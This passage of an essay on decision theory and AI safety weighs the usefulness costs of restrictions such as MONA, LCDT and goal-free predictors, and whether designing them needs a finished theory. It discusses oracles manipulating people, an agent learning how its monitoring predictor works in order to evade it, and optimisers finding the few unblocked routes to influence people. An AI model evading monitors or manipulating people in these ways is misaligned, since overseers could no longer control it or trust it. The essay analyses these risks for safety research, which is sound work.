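|---|---|---|
| No thought about distant superintelligences | Almost no paid work | Very low |
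| Choosing only by causal consequences | Some gains from dealing with agents that predict it | Low, but higher in negotiation |
| Rewarding an oracle only for hidden answers | Some answers, fast learning, and forecasts that allow for their own effects | Moderate |
| MONA | Strategies whose value overseers can't see in advance | High for long tasks |
| LCDT | Persuading, teaching, and planning around people's reactions | Very high, except for imitation |
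| A predictor with no stake in outcomes | Independent action | Very high for a company that sells agents |
| Behaviorist genie | Detailed understanding of people | Very high outside science and engineering |

The restriction that least reduces an agent's usefulness addresses a danger that many researchers consider remote. Those that address more familiar dangers, such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, limit long-term planning or influence over people, which also make an agent useful for running a project or serving customers. Competing developers are therefore likely to drop the restrictions that would do the most good.

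The table also depends on what a product is for. A weather forecaster doesn't need to persuade anyone, so making it a pure predictor reduces its usefulness only a little, but a sales agent that assumed it couldn't influence customers would be almost worthless.

Recommendations from researchers at AI companies give some idea of how willing developers are to accept these drawbacks. MONA came from Google DeepMind, but its designers don't recommend it for current systems. Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, want agents that learn among other agents and might eventually represent people in negotiations. The most detailed plan for a predictor without goals comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that doesn't depend on selling agents. These examples suggest that companies have little interest in the restrictions with the largest drawbacks, although research papers are weak evidence of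 what a company would do under pressure from regulators or after an accident.

A developer's private costs can also differ from the costs to everyone else. Suppose a restriction would reduce a company's profits by $10 million and prevent a 1% chance of $5 billion in damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so the restriction is worth having. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, it expects to save $5 million and does better without the restriction. If it were liable for all the damage, it would keep the restriction.

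A rule that applied to every developer would prevent competitors from gaining customers by dropping the restriction. Developers could also promise to adopt the restriction if their competitors do, like the programs that Alice and Bob submitted. But those programs can read each other's code, while developers usually can't inspect each other's training, so they would need outside inspectors or some other way to detect cheating. A ban on a narrow kind of thought would be especially hard to check, because a system that ignored it might behave just like one that obeyed it in ordinary work.

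Developers may find it easier to restrict only part of a product. A company could sell an unrestricted agent and use a predictor with no preferences over outcomes to block its dangerous actions. The company would keep much of its revenue, but the agent could still plan far ahead and reason about its copies. The product's safety would depend on the predictor recognising harmful plans made by an agent that may have learned how the predictor works.

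Competition also weakens Cohen's argument that the first powerful system would never meet a rival. He assumed a system with the right goals would come first. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the next system arrives about three months after the first. If a restriction delays a careful developer by four months, an unrestricted system arrives first, and the restricted one may have to bargain with it.

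## Whether avoiding the problem still requires the theory

A developer who accepts the cost of a restriction still has to specify it. To build an LCDT agent, someone has to decide what counts as an agent. To keep an AI from thinking about simulators, someone has to decide what counts as thinking about one. This suggests an argument that designers can't escape the missing theory by designing around it:

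1. A restriction has to name what it forbids, such as modelling a predictor, influencing an agent, or choosing for the sake of something the choice doesn't cause.
2. These notions belong to the unsolved theory. To say which links an agent should ignore, for example, a designer needs an account of what depends on the agent's choice and how.
3. A designer who lacks the theory therefore can't tell whether a restriction works.
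4. So avoiding the problem requires solving most of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, both of MIRI, have given arguments of this kind, though neither goes as far as the fourth step.

### Understanding more than one builds

In his 2018 discussion with Michael Cohen, Yudkowsky accepted that a limited first system could plausibly run on CDT. He still wanted its designers to understand LDT, because studying it would show them which thoughts to prevent a CDT agent from having.

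Yudkowsky compared this to programming. Someone who writes the most sophisticated program she can won't be able to debug it, so she should understand the theory of a program one step beyond the one she writes. For example, mergesort and quicksort are two standard ways to sort a list. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose mergesort because it was easier to debug. He would trust her much less if she chose mergesort because it was the best method she thought she could understand.

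The seller with two boxes is a good example of what he meant. A designer who knew only CDT would see no reason to forbid buying a box, but one who also knew EDT could work out in advance that the purchase loses money.

However, neither designer needs a finished theory. LDT is unfinished, since functional decision theory requires a notion of logical causation that nobody has supplied. Updateless decision theory also fits badly with logical inductors, because it follows the policy that looked best at the outset, when a logical inductor knows almost nothing. Yudkowsky could still use LDT to predict that a CDT agent would offer $9.99 out of $10. His argument is a good reason to study the rival theories and their hard cases, but it doesn't show that designers must wait for a complete theory.

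### Gaps in the understanding of good reasoning

Bensinger says MIRI's work on decision theory was never mainly about which theory to program into an AI. He doesn't mind if an AI comes to reason well by accident, provided the result is safe and reliable. He is worried because CDT and EDT both recommend strange behaviour in simple cases, which suggests that people misunderstand something basic about how decisions work.

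He draws an analogy with probability theory. Trial and error could produce a machine that reasons well about chances even if its builders didn't have the theory, much as evolution produced humans. But the builders couldn't predict which designs were promising or find the root cause when one failed. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, makes a similar comparison with rockets. Knowing the law of gravity isn't enough to build a rocket, but it makes building one much easier.

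On this view, a restriction can't replace the theory, because a restricted agent still has to evaluate options. The five-and-ten problem involves no predictors or copies, and some bargaining problems arise for purely causal agents too. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each suspects that the other will cooperate in one round out of a hundred as long as both keep to that pattern, and will otherwise never cooperate again. Keeping to the pattern earns each player an average of $10,990 per round, and each expects only about $1,000 per round from abandoning it. So both keep to it and never test their suspicions, which may be false, although they could have earned $1,000,000 per round by always cooperating. Limiting them to causal reasoning doesn't help, because the punishment they fear would be an ordinary effect of their choice.

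Some philosophers who favour CDT think its truth matters little to engineers. They treat it as a standard for judging whether a decision is rational, and they wouldn't necessarily build an AI that follows it. CDT can recommend building an AI that follows a different rule, as Son-of-CDT shows. Bensinger replies that what makes a decision good is much the same for a brain and a machine, just as arithmetic is the same for people and calculators. The philosophers' point is also less reassuring to someone designing a restriction, who may want an AI that takes both boxes because it is safer, even if it earns less.

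### Whether the notions have to be exact

Engineers can specify several restrictions in terms they can already define, without defining an agent or a logical counterfactual. For example, a counterfactual oracle's reward depends on a random device and a measurement, and MONA excludes rewards after the current step.

The theory becomes relevant when a designer asks what the trained system will do. For example, erasures may not stop an oracle from manipulating people if the oracle follows evidential decision theory (EDT). A designer can write the training rule without knowing this, but needs to know it to judge whether the rule is enough.

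A designer can also forbid something without defining it, by forbidding a broader category that is easier to define. For example, nobody has a good definition of deception, so *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* rules out all attempts to influence other agents, deceptive or not.

Evan Hubinger has since argued that LCDT makes specifying myopia no harder than specifying agency, and he suspects there are easier ways. He also thinks myopia is a more natural target than obedience. If usefulness doesn't matter, people already know how to build a myopic optimiser, but nobody knows how to build one that obeys humans. The link between myopia and agency is encouraging, because a designer who could identify agents would not also need a theory of deception. But agency is one of the things the missing theory should explain. Demski and Garrabrant warned that dividing the world into an agent and everything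 else already assumes most of the answer.

Koen Holtman points out that, in practice, a learned model might use a single variable for the whole room, including the people, vases and conveyor belts. Someone would then have to separate the people from the rest before LCDT could cut the right links. He thinks even an imperfect separation would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

LCDT also requires a prior probability for the agent's own act, which is itself a self-prediction. Shimi and Hubinger don't know how an agent should calculate it, though it makes no difference in their tests. A variation on Holtman's example of a football-playing agent shows how it can matter. The agent is about to take a penalty, and its chance of scoring depends on which way the goalkeeper dives:

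| Agent's kick | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 90% |
| Right | 90% | 20% |

Suppose the keeper watches the agent's run-up and always dives to the correct side. LCDT cuts the link from the kick to the dive, so the agent thinks the keeper is as likely to dive left as its prior says it is to kick left. If that probability is 80%, the agent estimates a 42% chance of scoring if it kicks left and 76% if it kicks right, so it kicks right. It does this whenever the prior probability of kicking left is above about 54%, and kicks left when it is below that. So if the agent starts out certain that it will kick to one side, it kicks to the other.

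The designer could set the prior at 50%, knowing it is inaccurate. The agent would then kick left, which is the better choice against this keeper. Holtman recommends a random prior for a different reason, to stop the agent from gaining by doing the unexpected. The rough solution works here only because the designer understands what goes wrong with a more accurate prior.

Whether a rough notion is good enough also depends on how the system behaves where the notion fails. Yudkowsky accepts that a practical ban on some subject needn't be perfect, and this seems right for a system with little reason to look for gaps. But suppose designers have blocked 990 of the 1,000 ways a system could influence people. If it chose among the 1,000 at random, it would influence people only 1% of the time, but if it searched for the most rewarding plan and influencing people brought high reward, it would use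 one of the ten remaining ways nearly every time.

The third premise, that designers can't tell whether a restriction works, is too strong. The Kimi experiment measured a shift towards CDT without any theory of logical counterfactuals. But designers can't use tests like this to predict how a system will behave in cases unlike those tested, and a theory might let them. Shimi and Hubinger hope that an overseer could eventually check whether a system's decisions fit LCDT and whether its causal graph marks the right things as agents. They think this would require a better way of marking agents. The check would also miss systems that are myopic in some other way.

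### Dewey's doubts about foundational research

Even if a better theory would help, research on it may not produce anything designers can use. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, reviewed MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" programme in 2017. The programme included decision theory and work on how agents should reason about themselves, their successors and unproved mathematical claims.

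Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for the programme. The version he found most convincing was that developers who don't understand how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. He agreed that CDT is unsatisfying as an account of how an AI should decide and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave only a 20% chance that mature results from the programme would significantly help people build safe AI if little other safety research took place. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10%.

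He had found no case in which a complete formal description of reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student had also reviewed five of MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, and their reviews suggested the work had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other technical research.

Dewey thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A very harmful decision would then have to follow from a series of steps that people endorsed. People can often judge such steps by common sense, without a definition of agency or causal influence. This reply is strong for ordinary decisions, but people disagree about Newcomb's problem, so a system that learned from their judgements could learn their confusion.

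Soares replied that some design choices seem small but are very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This choice was still causing security flaws decades later. But Soares did not expect most serious flaws in an advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system wouldn't work, or that its developers would see that it was unsafe but be unable to fix it.

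Dewey's doubts about applying the theory rested partly on a guess that advanced AI would resemble the machine learning of his time. That guess now looks mostly right, because today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from human writing and feedback. But developers also train them on long tasks by rewarding results, which doesn't ensure that a person would endorse each step.

Another machine-learning researcher similarly argues that updateless decision theory and logical induction do little to explain the Go program AlphaGo. A critic answers that probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory helped people understand how to build such systems. If so, the value of the newer research depends on whether it can succeed as well as those theories did. Dewey still wanted someone to pursue it, because few others would and his own estimate could be wrong.

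### Preventing disaster first

Some researchers would postpone the theory until after the first powerful AI systems are built. They expect these systems to be only somewhat more capable than people, and think ordinary training methods can make them safe. The systems could then help solve the theoretical problems before anyone builds much stronger AI. Yudkowsky similarly puts a limited system first, to stop the next AI from destroying the world.

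A commenter on *The argument from philosophical difficulty* similarly accepts that neglecting philosophy could lose a great deal of value, but doubts that efforts to achieve a fairly good future are doomed without much more philosophical progress. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, Carlsmith, a philosopher, suggests that people who may be deeply confused can put later, better-informed generations in a position to solve these questions.

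A restriction that only has to last until the theory is available needs much less theory behind it than a permanent one. But postponing the theory is safe only if nobody first does something irreversible that depends on it. For example, an AI might make a binding commitment to a rival or rewrite its own decision procedure. A CDT agent that improves itself may not arrive at the theory its designers would have chosen, because it builds Son-of-CDT, the successor that CDT itself recommends.

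### Leaving the question to humans or later AIs

One proposal is to make AI systems defer to humans on decision theory. Such a system would avoid actions that rely on a decision theory humans might reject on reflection, and help humans work out what they think. Its proponent thinks decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, since CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves in different ways and needn't ever agree. A critic expects more convergence, at least under some conditions, and draws a comparison with factual beliefs: agents who start with different beliefs can come to agree on a fact only if none of them ruled it out at the start.

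Deference is also a restriction, so someone has to define when an action relies on a disputed theory. A simple rule would allow only actions that CDT, EDT and LDT all recommend. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the rule would allow no action, because CDT disagrees with the other two. The AI could stop and ask a person, but that would help only if the game allowed it to wait.

Wei Dai would prefer an AI to solve decision theory for itself through careful philosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he recalls that he and others made progress on decision theory but found it "pretty hard" to solve fully. This led him to ask how philosophy works and whether AI systems could be good at it. Any theory people choose now might have a flaw that other agents could exploit, so he would put superhuman computing power into philosophy before using it to follow any particular theory.

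He also sees a serious risk that the AI would do philosophy badly. He worries less about it settling on CDT than about subtler mistakes, such as simulating a rival for too long, which would give the rival a reason to commit to accepting only a one-sided deal.

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of plan in 2012, arguing that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer, not because the calculation is too long for a human. He compared the plan to claiming to have a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of computing time. A commenter on *Some of Eliezer's founder effects on the AI alignment/x-safety field* is more hopeful, and thinks theoretical computer science can restate philosophical problems in a form people can solve.

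The question has become more practical as AI systems have improved. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog considers it reasonably likely that AI systems could do good philosophy, but notes that people generally can't verify the answers. High scores on DTBench don't show that a model can do good philosophy, because it can know what each decision theory recommends without being able to tell which theory is right. In a 2026 interview with the research organisation Forethought, Wei Dai discussed whether AI systems will inevitably be worse at philosophy than at coding, mathematics and science.

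DiGiovanni argues that people can't leave all of these questions to AI systems, because the first systems trusted with them need the right starting attitudes. In an imagined dialogue, two copies of a well-intentioned AI consider trading with distant superintelligences. One copy gives a probability of 0.213 that a certain kind of superintelligence makes decisions the way the copy does. It says it trusts the principles behind that number because they have worked well before, but the other copy points out that those same principles define what counts as working well. They decide to consult their developers' idealised views, but can't say what "idealised" means.

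An AI's starting attitudes can also have lasting effects. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wiser" using its current rules for forming beliefs. If it later rejects those rules, it will still be bound by them. Its developers could have avoided this without a theory of logical counterfactuals, but they would have had to think about which of its assumptions should stay open to revision. DiGiovanni leaves open how much of this thinking people should do before handing such questions to AI.
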